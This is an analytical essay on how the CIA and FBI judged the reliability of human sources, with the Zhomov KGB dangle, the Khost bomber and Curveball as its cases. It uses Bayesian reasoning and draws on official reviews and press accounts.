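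By 1987 Gerber was head of the Soviet division. He and his deputy, Paul Redmond, were suspicious of Zhomov but decided to accept him. They reasoned that he would be a valuable source if he was genuine, and that if he was a dangle, his reports would show what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe. This reasoning was sound as long as everyone who used the reports knew about the doubt. People who used reports from other Soviet double agents in these years did not always know about such doubts. According to The Spokesman-Review, Senator Arlen Specter said that information from such agents had given the United States an exaggerated view of Soviet military strength.

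### Vague answers and split votes

After his first deliveries, Zhomov never again gave the CIA anything certain to hurt the KGB. He claimed to have only occasional access to information that an officer in his position should have been able to get easily. Earlier KGB dangles had used the same excuse.

The division's counterintelligence officers wanted to ask Zhomov questions that would test whether he was genuine. Some of the division's leaders resisted, worrying that sharp questions would "make him mad" and he would stop cooperating. When the CIA did ask, the counterintelligence officers found his answers vague or improbable. He said he was saving his most sensitive information until he was safely out of the country. This was a reasonable excuse, because a source who has told everything has less to bargain with. But Zhomov never asked when he could leave, as a man waiting to escape probably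 would have.

In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former officer of the same KGB directorate, defected in New Jersey. He recognised a photograph of GTPROLOGUE as his old colleague Zhomov, which is how the CIA learned his name. Papushin did not seem to know that Zhomov was a double agent, but he said Zhomov was happily married and adored his daughter, whereas Zhomov had given his failing marriage as one of his reasons for wanting to leave. A colleague can easily be wrong about another man's marriage, so this was only moderately strong evidence. It was valuable because Papushin, unlike the false volunteers, apparently did not get his account from the people running Zhomov.

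By April 1990 only five people at headquarters had full access to the case. After each exchange with Zhomov they took an informal vote on whether he was genuine, and a majority said yes only about half the time.

### The escape of July 1990

The officers settled the question by offering to get Zhomov out of the Soviet Union, which he said he wanted. If he was genuine, he should come. Milt Bearden, who had succeeded Gerber as head of the Soviet division, recommended the plan, and the agency approved it on 5 April 1990. Zhomov agreed to go and supplied photographs for a false American passport, which the CIA left for him at a hiding place in Moscow. He was to leave Russia for Estonia on 10 July and take a ferry to Helsinki.

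By 14 July he had not arrived. That night Mike Cline, the new head of the Moscow station, took the Red Arrow with his wife in case Zhomov tried to explain. A man who may have been Zhomov slipped her an angry note. The writer said that the identity in the passport was too risky to use, and that he would have to lie low and get in touch when it was safe. In Leningrad, the Clines were under unusually heavy surveillance, and Zhomov was plainly visible among the watchers. The division's leaders concluded that he had been under KGB control from the beginning.

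On its own, his failure to arrive was weaker evidence than his arrival would have been, because genuine sources also lose their nerve or get caught. If 60% of genuine sources and 1% of controlled ones would have turned up, his arrival would have multiplied the odds that he was genuine by 60, while his absence divided them by only about 2.5. The officers reached their conclusion by combining his absence with the note and what they saw in Leningrad. The test also showed the KGB one of the CIA's escape routes and a sample of its altered passports.

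It is unclear how much the deception helped Ames. Orleans finds no evidence that the CIA ever preferred Zhomov's explanation to the possibility of a spy, though he thinks the KGB may have wanted only to gain time. The search for a spy slowed greatly between 1988 and 1990, but the CIA Inspector General attributes this to other work that seemed more urgent and blames senior managers for giving the search too little attention and too few resources. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994.

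Ames did not know that Zhomov was working for the KGB, and in 1990 he warned his handlers about Zhomov. This gave the KGB a way to check Ames, because it already knew every detail of the Zhomov operation. If Ames had left out or misreported something he should have known, his handlers could have seen it at once.

### Four ways to check a source nobody can meet

Redmond later wrote about four ways to validate a source in a "denied area", a place such as Moscow where the opposing service watches so closely that normal meetings are impossible. The four are a source inside the opposing service, the value of the intelligence, confirmation from other sources, and the circumstances of the case, especially how it began.

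None of these worked well with Zhomov. A source inside the KGB might have exposed him at once, but Ames had betrayed the most likely ones. The closest substitute was Papushin, who arrived two and a half years into the case and knew only part of the truth. Zhomov's early information seemed valuable because the KGB had chosen it for that purpose. The main confirmation of his reports was the arrival of the false volunteers, whom the KGB had also sent.

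The way the case began was the most informative of the four. A stranger appeared with an explanation for the problem that most worried the CIA and immediately offered to spy, with a complete plan for doing it. Orleans notes that the KGB's own foreign intelligence officers would have taken such an offer and plan as signs of a dangle. This was not proof, because genuine volunteers in Moscow also had to be careful, and some would certainly have planned ahead.

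Officers elsewhere could also give a source a polygraph test or have him followed. Zhomov never stayed long enough for a polygraph, and he was in charge of the surveillance teams himself. In 1987, after earlier failures, the CIA had begun developing a formal process for validating its agents, but it did not introduce the process to the Directorate of Operations until 1991.

### What a damaging report is worth

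The officers could also test each of Zhomov's deliveries by how much it harmed the KGB, as in the Nosenko dispute. If a genuine source has a 0.2 chance of delivering a true report that seriously damages the KGB, and a controlled source has a 0.01 chance, one such report multiplies the odds that the source is genuine by 20. The votes at headquarters were roughly even, and an officer who began with even odds would be about 95% sure after one such report that the source was genuine.

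For most of the Cold War, 0.01 would have been a sensible guess. The KGB was very reluctant to release real secrets through double agents, partly because its officers feared that someone senior would later decide they had given away too much. Ames said that nobody in the Soviet military would sign for the release of even a worthless document, for fear of being shot as a traitor.

But the KGB would lose little by giving up an occasional surveillance file to protect a man who had betrayed nearly all of the CIA's Soviet sources. If the KGB was willing to do that, the chance might rise to 0.1, and the same report would only double the odds. The officer doesn't know which figure applies. If he thinks there is one chance in five that the KGB has become more willing to give up files, the average is 0.028 (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1).

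| What the officer believes about the KGB | Chance that a controlled source delivers the report | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the source is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hardly ever pays the price | 0.01 | 20 | 95% |
| There is one chance in five that it will pay | 0.028 | about 7 | 88% |
| It is willing to pay | 0.1 | 2 | 67% |

The CIA did not know that Ames was spying for the KGB, so officers who had not considered that there might be a spy among them were the most likely to underestimate how much true information the KGB would give away.

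Zhomov's best reports probably did not belong in this calculation, because they did the KGB little harm. The list of lost sources revealed arrests that the CIA mostly knew about. The forecast required five months of KGB work on the false volunteers, but that work also kept the Moscow station busy. A report can be secret, true and important to the reader without doing much damage to the side that supplied it.

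A long period without damaging reports is also evidence that a source is controlled. Suppose Zhomov made ten more deliveries and none hurt the KGB. If each delivery has a 0.2 chance of doing damage when the source is genuine and a 0.01 chance when he is controlled, a genuine source would go this long without a damaging report about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and a controlled source about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Even odds that Zhomov was genuine would fall to about 1 to 8, or only to about 1 to 3 if the KGB was willing to give up damaging information. His excuse that he was saving his best information would weaken this evidence further, but each delivery that did no damage would still have given the officers more reason to doubt him.

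### The doctor who offered al-Qaeda's leaders

On 30 December 2009, a Jordanian doctor named Humam Khalil al-Balawi arrived at a CIA base near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, to report on al-Qaeda. He detonated a bomb hidden under his clothes, killing seven CIA employees and contractors and two other people, including Sharif Ali bin Zeid, the Jordanian intelligence officer who had recruited him.

The journalist Joby Warrick based *The Triple Agent*, his book about the attack, on more than 200 interviews, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. In a review of the same title for the CIA's journal, Garber explains that bin Zeid brought al-Balawi in for questioning in January 2009 because al-Balawi had been writing violent anti-Western blogs under false names. Al-Balawi seemed to give in after three days. Bin Zeid offered him large sums for information on al-Qaeda's leaders, and al-Balawi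 proposed going to Pakistan's tribal areas to look for them.

He soon seemed to be succeeding. That autumn he sent bin Zeid a video of himself with Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, a close aide to Osama bin Laden. In November he wrote that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, whom no Westerner had seen since 2002. His description of Zawahiri's medical condition matched what the CIA had on file.

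The medical details were a good test of al-Balawi's access, because a fabricator would have had great difficulty guessing them. They could not test his loyalty, since Zawahiri could have supplied them himself. According to Brookings' *The remarkable case of the triple agent and the bombing in Khost* (2019), Zawahiri was directing the deception. The videos had the same weakness. Al-Balawi could get close to al-Qaeda's leaders because he was on their side, so stronger signs of access were less useful for judging whether he would betray them.

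Al-Qaeda may also have sacrificed more than the KGB did. NPR's *CIA Base Bomber Considered A Valuable Informant*, published within days of the attack, quotes an anonymous former intelligence official who said that al-Balawi's reports had enabled the CIA to kill low-level al-Qaeda members with missiles. If al-Qaeda's leaders knowingly gave up those men, they were willing to lose several of their own members for the attack, and the damage his reports did was weak evidence that he was genuine. But the official may have been wrong. He also said that al-Balawi had met CIA officers before, while Garber writes that none had met him. Warrick's *In New Video, CIA Bomber Says He Lured Targets with Doctored Intelligence* (2010) reports that al-Balawi claimed, in a recording released after his death, that his information about targets was misleading.

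Some Jordanian officers thought the case had been too easy. Darren LaBonte, the CIA officer who worked with bin Zeid in Amman, said al-Balawi was "too good to be true". He worried that too many people were involved, that the case was moving too fast and that al-Balawi was setting the terms. Zhomov had also set the terms, but he did so to avoid a meeting, while al-Balawi needed one. Al-Balawi held out for a place in Pakistan but eventually agreed to come to the base.

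### What the CIA's review found

CIA director Leon Panetta announced the results of an internal review in October 2010. His message to staff, printed in Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing* (2010), says that al-Balawi's access to extremists was confirmed and that he had already supplied information the agency had "independently verified". But the CIA had not fully vetted him or taken enough security precautions. Garber writes that al-Balawi never underwent formal counterintelligence vetting. Warrick's book suggests that the CIA was busy with two wars and relied on the allied service that had recruited al-Balawi, and that senior officials badly wanted a success against al-Qaeda.

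According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA inquiry finds ‘systemic breakdowns’ in Afghan bombing that killed agents*, the review also found that a Jordanian intelligence officer had warned a CIA officer in Amman, 25 days before the attack, that al-Balawi might be a double agent. The CIA officer told neither headquarters nor the base. Panetta thought this decision was wrong but reasonable, because the suspicion was not clear enough. But even a vague suspicion matters when other people have doubts of their own, and the officers planning the meeting could not consider this one because they never heard it. So many parts of the agency were involved that nobody seemed to know who was in charge. Some officers also used email and instant messages instead of official cables, so important facts did not reach everyone who needed them.

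The base's guards let al-Balawi through without searching him. One of Panetta's aides said the CIA had not wanted its Afghan guards to search him, and a large group of officers had gone out to meet him "to make him feel welcome". CIA security officers were about to search him when he set off the bomb. Charles Faddis, a retired case officer, told the Los Angeles Times that someone could have searched him in the car, as was routine. Even an officer who was 95% sure that al-Balawi was genuine would have had a one in 20 chance of meeting an enemy. A search might have offended him, but it would have protected the officers whether or not he was genuine.

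Panetta did not blame or discipline any individual, which Faddis called a lack of accountability. He approved 23 changes, including a team in the Counterterrorism Center to vet high-risk, high-reward sources and a rule that everyone entering a CIA base must be searched. He also told staff that the agency would keep up the pace of its operations against terrorists, although the review had found that the CIA's determination to disrupt al-Qaeda contributed to the attack.

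## Curveball and Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories

An allied service had recruited the Khost bomber, and the CIA did little checking of its own. The United States had already made a similar mistake with Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi in Germany whose codename was Curveball. He said that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, but the laboratories did not exist. American officials issued about 100 reports of his claims, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented them to the United Nations (UN) in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. When Powell spoke, only one American official had met Curveball.

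The fullest official account is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005). President Bush appointed the commission to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. Its staff read internal CIA messages and interviewed hundreds of officials, but did not interview Curveball or the Germans who handled him. Five senior German officials gave their version anonymously in the Los Angeles Times article *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (2005).

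### An asylum seeker's story

Al-Janabi flew to Munich on a tourist visa in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He first told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and would go to prison if he returned to Iraq. His story changed at a refugee centre near Nuremberg. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he was a chemical engineer who had led a team that equipped trucks to produce germs, under cover of a programme to improve crop yields. He named six sites but said he had visited only one, a group of warehouses at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad.

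Iraqi refugees often exaggerated what they knew, and a former American official who had helped question about 50 of them in Germany called most of their information "garbage". But Curveball's story matched what Western experts already suspected. UN inspectors had wondered since 1992 whether Iraq was using trucks for biological weapons, though some ice cream trucks they once stopped in Baghdad contained only ice cream. Iraq had also hidden a large biological weapons programme until 1995.

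The BND was in the best position to check Curveball. It gave him two case officers and a team of scientists, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. They had him help build a scale model of Djerf al-Nadaf, which was a good test because he had to commit to where the trucks entered and left. But according to the Los Angeles Times, the BND never tried to check his background.

### The service that called itself a conduit

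Curveball spoke a mixture of Arabic, English and some German, often through an interpreter. The BND sent summaries in German to a US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) team in Munich. The team translated them into English and wrote its own summaries, which the DIA's Defense HUMINT Service sent to the rest of American intelligence. CIA artists drew the trucks from Curveball's rough sketches, and analysts studied the drawings.

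Counts of the resulting reports differ slightly. The newspaper gives 95, the WMD Commission "almost 100", and the blog Musings on Iraq (2011) 112.

Defense HUMINT did not try to validate Curveball. One of its officials told the commission's staff that it was only a "conduit" and that validation was the analysts' job. On this view, a source was valid if analysts believed his information. A source then gets a good grade for saying something believable, so grading him is no different from grading his report. The commission pointed out that analysts can judge whether a story is consistent and technically possible. The officers who collect it have to find out whether the source had the access he claims, what he wants and whether someone else controls him.

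That was harder to do without meeting him, and the Germans refused to allow a meeting. They said Curveball hated Americans and spoke no English. In a 2011 essay, Kundnani summarises a different explanation from a book by the journalist Bob Drogin. Curveball had said that Iraq was using German-made equipment, and a senior German official feared a scandal. A BND handler who resented American intelligence then told his superiors that Curveball was anti-American, which gave them an excuse to refuse. When CIA investigators visited Curveball's parents after the invasion, his mother said he loved Americans and showed them a bedroom full of posters of American rock stars.

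Defense HUMINT could still have asked for transcripts of Curveball's interviews, sent questions for the Germans to ask him, or asked other services what they thought. The CIA's Directorate of Operations routinely tried to assess sources it could not meet, but it did not ask for Curveball's transcripts until 24 January 2003, with a deadline three days later.

### The doctor who met him

In May 2000 the Germans let one American see Curveball. The commission describes the American as a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA, while the newspaper calls him a CIA doctor. American officials understood Curveball to have said he was present when an accident with biological agents killed several of his colleagues. The American was to find out whether Curveball's blood contained antibodies from exposure or vaccination.

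The result was inconclusive. The Germans had introduced the doctor as a German, so he kept quiet, but he heard Curveball speaking excellent English to other people in the room. He also thought Curveball had a bad hangover and might be an alcoholic, which German officials later denied. Curveball's English was the more useful discovery because it showed the BND had given the Americans false information about its source.

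The German officials told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had only heard rumours of an accident. If so, the blood test checked a claim he had never made. The Germans had a reason to play down his claims after the war, but the Americans were working from translated summaries and could easily have misunderstood him. The interview transcripts might have settled the question.

### Why a workable design proved little

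The reports went to WINPAC, the CIA's centre for analysing foreign weapons programmes. Its analysts checked the information and found it detailed, technically sound and consistent with earlier intelligence. According to FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* (2006), the biological weapons expert Milton Leitenberg noticed a brief reference in the commission's report to American contractors who had replicated the design and found that "it works". It is unclear what they built, but it could show only that such a laboratory was possible.

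Suppose that 95% of genuine engineers would describe a workable design, and that 70% of chemical engineers who were inventing a story could do so. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which would raise odds of 4 to 1 that Curveball was genuine to a little over 5 to 1.

The same analysts had much stronger evidence against him. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of Djerf al-Nadaf showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took. If such a conflict arises in 5% of true accounts and 50% of invented ones, it divides the odds that his account was true by ten, to about 1 to 2. The analysts discounted this evidence, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. This was possible, but they needed a reason to think Iraq had done it here.

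In a memorandum, the CIA acknowledged that UN inspectors had searched for mobile laboratories for years without success, but interpreted this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. Finding a laboratory would have supported the theory that Iraq had them, so failing to find one was at least weak evidence against it. Several human sources also said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss these sources as part of an Iraqi deception, holding them to a much stricter standard than Curveball.

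### More confidence without new reports

American assessments of Iraq's biological weapons became steadily more certain.

| Date | Assessment |
|---|---|
| May 1999, before Curveball | Iraq was "probably continuing work" on biological agents |
| December 2000 | A single credible source "suggests" that Iraq has produced agents, but this is unconfirmed |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
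| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence) |

The last assessment comes from a National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement. The Germans had finished questioning Curveball a year earlier, so new information from him cannot explain the increase in certainty between 2001 and 2002. The Los Angeles Times reports that analysts had instead calculated the maximum output of seven mobile laboratories running nonstop for six months.

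The estimate attributed the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources", although Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and each of the others had supplied one. It also described him as a defector whom the intelligence agencies considered "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought that someone had vetted him.

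Curveball's story also affected judgements on subjects he had not reported on. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports pushed them the other way, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

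### The three sources who seemed to confirm him

The first supporting source was an Iraqi civil engineer, also an asylum seeker, who reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable biological weapons facilities. He said Iraq was filling warheads at one near Baghdad, but satellite images did not show it. In October 2003 he flatly contradicted his earlier report. CIA analysts asked Defense HUMINT to find out why, but the commission found that Defense HUMINT supplied no further information and never recalled or corrected the report.

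The second was a former major in Iraqi intelligence. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group campaigning to overthrow Saddam Hussein, brought him to the DIA. Defense HUMINT questioned him in February 2002 and issued one report of his claim that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. A foreign intelligence service and the CIA soon judged him a fabricator, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice, also called a burn notice.

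It did not recall his report or attach the notice to the electronic copy. Analysts who found the report had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious. In July they began using his information again. It went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT manager who knew about the notice attended two of the meetings where officials checked the speech, but he said he had not realised that the information came from this source. Burn notices under the 1957 rules had also left readers to find a fabricator's earlier reports themselves.

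The third supporting source also provided a single report, about trucks and railway cars fitted with equipment for growing microbes. WINPAC's analysts cited him as a reason to believe Curveball. But the foreign service that handled him would not tell the Americans who he was, so they could not know whether his information was independent of Curveball's. The Los Angeles Times says that all three supporting sources "turned out to be frauds", but the published evidence against this one is weaker. *ISG Investigation of Iraq’s Reported Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Capability* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, reports only that investigators could not corroborate the other sources' claims.

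Some of the apparent agreement between governments was circular. At a 2001 meeting, all the intelligence services present judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable, but they were largely assessing one man's story.

### What the Germans told the Americans

By early 2001 the BND was telling the CIA that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his information because of the technical detail. It also said that it was not convinced he was wholly reliable and that some of his behaviour seemed typical of fabricators.

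The most serious warning about Curveball is also the most disputed. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, says he met the BND's Washington representative for lunch in late September or early October 2002 and asked for access to Curveball. By his account, the German said Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and was probably a fabricator, but that the BND would deny this publicly to avoid embarrassment. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) compares this account with the memoir of George Tenet, then director of the CIA, who wrote that the German later denied calling Curveball a fabricator and remembered warning only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify.

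Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister at the time, supports the milder version. According to Kundnani, Fischer wrote that Germany had passed on Curveball's claims with a warning that they might be right or completely wrong. But the BND never officially disowned Curveball, and it kept paying him until 2008. Even the private warning was hard to interpret, because the German government publicly opposed a war. Drumheller himself worried that the BND might be playing down Curveball for that reason.

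### What reached Tenet and McLaughlin

Drumheller says he passed the warning to three CIA offices, including WINPAC, but did not think it very important at first. He assumed the agency had plenty of other evidence.

On 19 December an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to decide what to make of Curveball. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that nobody had vetted him. She said his story had improved while he needed permission to stay in Germany, and he had become less helpful once he had it. The supposed corroboration, she said, showed only that he had been to certain places, not that he knew anything about weapons there. WINPAC's analyst replied that his information was detailed, accurate and supported by another source. The Los Angeles Times reports that in one such argument, the analyst said she had confirmed many details on the internet,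 and the operations officer answered that Curveball had got them there too.

McLaughlin's assistant regarded the analyst as the expert and wrote a summary that played down the doubts. The next day the BND again refused access to Curveball, but agreed to let the Americans use his information publicly if they protected him. Tenet says he never saw the BND president's letter to him and heard only that the Germans had cleared the material.

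In January Drumheller saw a draft of Powell's speech. He says he warned McLaughlin in person that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin told the WMD Commission that he did not remember any such meeting, that his calendar did not show one, and that he would never have let the information into the speech after such a warning. Henoch and James Pavitt, the head of the Directorate of Operations, both remembered Drumheller telling them about the conversation around that time. Neither had witnessed it, but if their recollections are right, Drumheller did not invent the story after the war.

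McLaughlin remembered his assistant mentioning some issues with Curveball in passing. He also remembered asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances. This suggests that he had heard some doubts, but not necessarily the word "fabricator".

The night before the speech, Tenet called Drumheller to get another official's phone number. Drumheller says he warned Tenet during the call that the German reporting had problems, and that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball.

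The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but not that he had heard all the reasons for them. It noticed that the criticism became milder when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the agency. It had not taken testimony under oath and did not decide who was telling the truth. Prados is less cautious and finds Tenet's and McLaughlin's statements hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

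On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany wrote to headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information, and urged headquarters to think very seriously before using it on such an important subject. Powell spent days at the CIA trying to remove weak evidence from his speech, but nobody told him about these doubts.

### The speech and the warehouse

On 5 February 2003 Powell told the UN Security Council about an "eyewitness" who had been at the site when 12 technicians died. The BND official in charge of the case watched on television and was shocked. He had assumed that the Americans had much better evidence from satellites and special forces, and says that they had repeatedly told the BND of three or four other sources. Drumheller had made a similar assumption about WINPAC, and both men were relying on checks that they thought somebody else had made.

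Three days later UN inspectors searched Djerf al-Nadaf. A microbiologist crawled into the locked warehouse and took samples, which contained no trace of biological agents. The negative results were fairly weak evidence, because the supposed accident had happened more than four years earlier. The building itself was much more informative, because it had no doors where Curveball had said they were, and a solid wall six feet high surrounded most of it.

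On 7 March the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that searches had found no evidence of mobile production facilities. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

### How investigators exposed him

Most of the evidence against Curveball emerged after the invasion, when investigators could inspect Iraqi records and talk to people who had known him.

| Check | Curveball's claim | What investigators found | When |
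|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Trucks used entrances at both ends of the warehouse | A wall blocked the route | 2001 |
| Visits to the site | The same | No doors at either end | From February 2003 |
| Named colleagues | They had designed the laboratories with him | They denied the project existed and did not know him | Summer 2003 |
| Employment records | He worked on the project from 1995 | His employer fired him in 1995 | Autumn 2003 |
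| Travel records | He was present at a fatal accident in 1998 | He was outside Iraq at the time | January 2004 |
| Direct questioning | His account was true | He could not explain the contradictions | March 2004 |

The Iraq Survey Group visited the warehouse six times. It found continuous sheet metal at both ends, with no sign that anyone had removed a door, and established that the walls outside were there by 1997, when Curveball said the trucks were using the building. It also questioned more than 60 people. Some were evasive, and workers had altered parts of the warehouse, so no single interview or visit was conclusive. But no one it questioned supported his story, and the records independently contradicted it.

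His personnel file also showed that he had been a trainee engineer who finished last in his university class, not first as he claimed. However, the group found that he had once had access to both the real seed project and Iraq's biological weapons programme. The seed project's designers had considered a mobile unit before choosing fixed ones, so he may have built his story on something he had heard at work. This fits the pattern the CIA described in 1976, in which sources begin inventing after they lose access.

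In March 2004 the Germans finally let a CIA officer question Curveball. The officer, who spoke fluent German, went through the details with him for days and showed him satellite images of the sites. Curveball mumbled, said he did not know or suggested that someone had doctored the images, and eventually stopped answering. Drumheller recalls that the officer concluded within about a week that Curveball was lying.

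The Americans had missed an earlier chance to test him. In spring 2003, troops found two trailers carrying equipment, and officials had Curveball look at photographs of them. He said some components resembled those he had installed. The CIA and DIA treated this as support for their belief that the trailers were weapons laboratories, but the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. If the officials had mixed in photographs of unrelated machinery, his answers might have helped them judge his reliability.

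### The slow withdrawal

WINPAC analysts who had gone to Iraq to investigate concluded by the end of October 2003 that Curveball's reporting was all false. One of them had been among his strongest supporters. When the analyst brought his findings back to headquarters, his director accused him of "making waves", and he later had to leave WINPAC. Senior managers wanted to delay a retraction until the search of Iraq was complete and the CIA had questioned Curveball, and they also worried about how it would look.

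The CIA and Defense HUMINT withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. Finding them all took more than a month. By March 2005 WINPAC had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons programme.

CBS News revealed al-Janabi's real name in 2007, and in February 2011 he admitted to the Guardian that he had lied. RFE/RL quotes him as saying that he "had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime" and was proud of it. But he also said, "Maybe I was right, maybe I was not right." CBS News' *Curve Ball* reports that he told an interviewer in the same year that "telling the truth is not for me".

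The records had already shown that he was a fabricator before he admitted it. His admission adds a motive, but the motive is flattering and he had a long history of lying. The CIA thought he had wanted asylum, a motive that better explains why he largely stopped cooperating in 2001 after receiving it. Investigators found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had coached him, although his brother had worked as a bodyguard for its leader, Ahmad Chalabi.

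### How much political pressure mattered

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had made analysts change a judgement. The analysts all denied it, and an internal CIA inquiry found no such evidence either. The timing partly supports their denial, because WINPAC accepted Curveball's story in early 2000, a year before Bush became president.

But the analysts' denials are limited evidence, since people may not notice how others' expectations affect their judgement. The commission described a climate in which analysts expected a war, assumed the worst because American troops might face these weapons, and believed that managers would not welcome dissent. The warnings became much stronger after the September 2001 attacks, although Curveball had provided no new reports. The commission had no mandate to investigate how political leaders used the intelligence.

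Just before Powell's speech, the doctor who had met Curveball wrote to his supervisor with his doubts. The supervisor replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that "the Powers That Be" were probably not very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The supervisor later said this was only his own opinion.

Kundnani also thinks the United States would probably have invaded even without Curveball. But he argues that the Germans made war slightly more likely by keeping the CIA away from Curveball, because American officers could not see how weak his story was.

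### The commission's remedies

The commission concluded that a source who lied was worse than no human source at all, as the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* (2005) reports. It wanted the agencies to test important sources more seriously and tell readers what they had been unable to check. It did not want them to reject every unvetted source, because they would have lost a great deal of foreign reporting. It also thought the CIA's leaders should have pressed the Germans much harder for access to Curveball, even if this damaged relations between the services.

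The CIA had already introduced fuller descriptions of sources in September 2004, partly to help analysts tell whether several reports came from the same person. Agencies that supplied human intelligence for a national estimate now had to review the reliability of their sources, and a new senior official oversaw this work. Defense HUMINT had begun attaching fabrication notices to a source's old reports and reissuing them. The CIA's director was working on a similar system for all the agencies, but they still had no way to trace which finished assessments had relied on a particular source.

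The commission doubted that new procedures would be enough. Defense HUMINT still called itself a conduit in 2005. The commission recommended that the new director of national intelligence consider rebuilding, reorganising or closely supervising Defense HUMINT, WINPAC and an Army centre that had misjudged other Iraqi equipment.

The commission found that CIA officers sometimes treated the agency's validation procedures as an exercise in "checking the boxes". The procedures were still better than none, and Bush made them the model for other agencies later that year. But officers did not use them with the Khost bomber.

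## FBI informants with long records and the Smirnov case

FBI agents can usually meet their informants when they like, whereas American officers could not question Curveball until 2004. Written rules also set how often agents should review each informant. The bureau uses informants in criminal cases and to collect intelligence, and paid them an average of $42 million a year in total between 2012 and 2018. The best public account of how it checks them is the Justice Department Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management* (2019), based partly on interviews with more than 100 FBI officials.

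### The reviews an informant should get

The Attorney General's guidelines set the basic rules. The Justice Department last revised them in 2006, largely because of James "Whitey" Bulger, a gangster who committed murders while he was an FBI informant and fled after his handling agent tipped him off. Since then, anyone who has been an informant for more than five consecutive years has counted as long-term and needed extra checks, partly because the agent and informant may have become too friendly. In May 2019, nearly a fifth of the FBI's informants were long-term.

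| Review | Who is responsible | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report on every informant | The handling agent writes it and a senior field office manager reviews it | Agents often pasted in text from earlier years, and headquarters had stopped reading the reports |
| Permission for one agent to keep an informant beyond five years | The head of the field office | In a sample of 37 cases, 8 gave no reason, and the FBI produced no evidence of any refusal |
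| Enhanced review of long-term informants every five years | FBI headquarters | Nearly half of long-term informants were waiting for one |
| Approval to go on using a long-term informant | A committee of FBI and Justice Department officials | Two people made most of the decisions |

(The committee does not review informants who report on national security.)

The enhanced review offers the best chance of catching someone who has been sending false reports for years. Under the FBI's manual, reviewers should find and verify everything the informant has reported. But in late 2015 headquarters introduced a shorter version to deal with its backlog. Reviewers read one year of the file in depth, searched some databases and assessed how much the informant had contributed. They didn't corroborate any of the reporting, so a productive fabricator could have done well.

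### A backlog nobody could count

The inspector general's office removed the number of overdue reviews from the public version of the audit because the Justice Department considered it classified, and left only the phrase "nearly half". The auditors could not confirm even the classified figure, because the FBI's database did not reliably show which informants had passed the five-year mark. Staff had to build a spreadsheet by hand.

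One cause of the backlog was a scoring system that the FBI began developing in 2011 to direct reviewers to the riskiest informants. Each risk factor was worth between 2 and 5 points, and long service was worth 3, too few to put anyone in the top group without other risks. In December 2015 the FBI stopped counting long service, which officials told the auditors was not a useful sign of risk. They may have been right, since the audit describes several scandals involving long-term informants but does not compare how often long-term and newer informants cause trouble. But the guidelines still required the reviews, and the officials had not asked the department to change the guidelines.

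Headquarters also lost most of its validation staff, going from 213 people in February 2010 to 29 in March 2019, after the FBI gave up analyst posts because it expected budget cuts and later moved them to field offices. For about a year from July 2017, one supervisor handled all the long-term reviews. She told the auditors that she had not been adequately trained, and she then trained her successor.

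The unit that took over the work in 2019 had 18 analysts. Each would complete two long-term reviews a quarter, so the unit would complete 144 a year. If the FBI had 2,000 long-term informants, for example, 400 reviews would fall due every year, and the backlog would keep growing.

### Doubts that analysts could not write down

Several analysts told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that they had instructions to state only facts in their reports, without analysis, conclusions or recommendations. One said he could call an agent to suggest a polygraph or an operational test, but could not put the suggestion in the informant's validation report.

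Agents and prosecutors had a practical reason to want informants' files free of criticism. If an informant testifies, the defence may be entitled to see evidence that damages his credibility, and some prosecutors' offices would not use a witness whose file contained criticism. CIA officers complained in 1976 of similar rewards for keeping quiet. Leaving criticism out of an FBI file could also hurt the prosecution, because its lawyers might fail to disclose evidence they were required to share. It also left the next handling agent without a warning.

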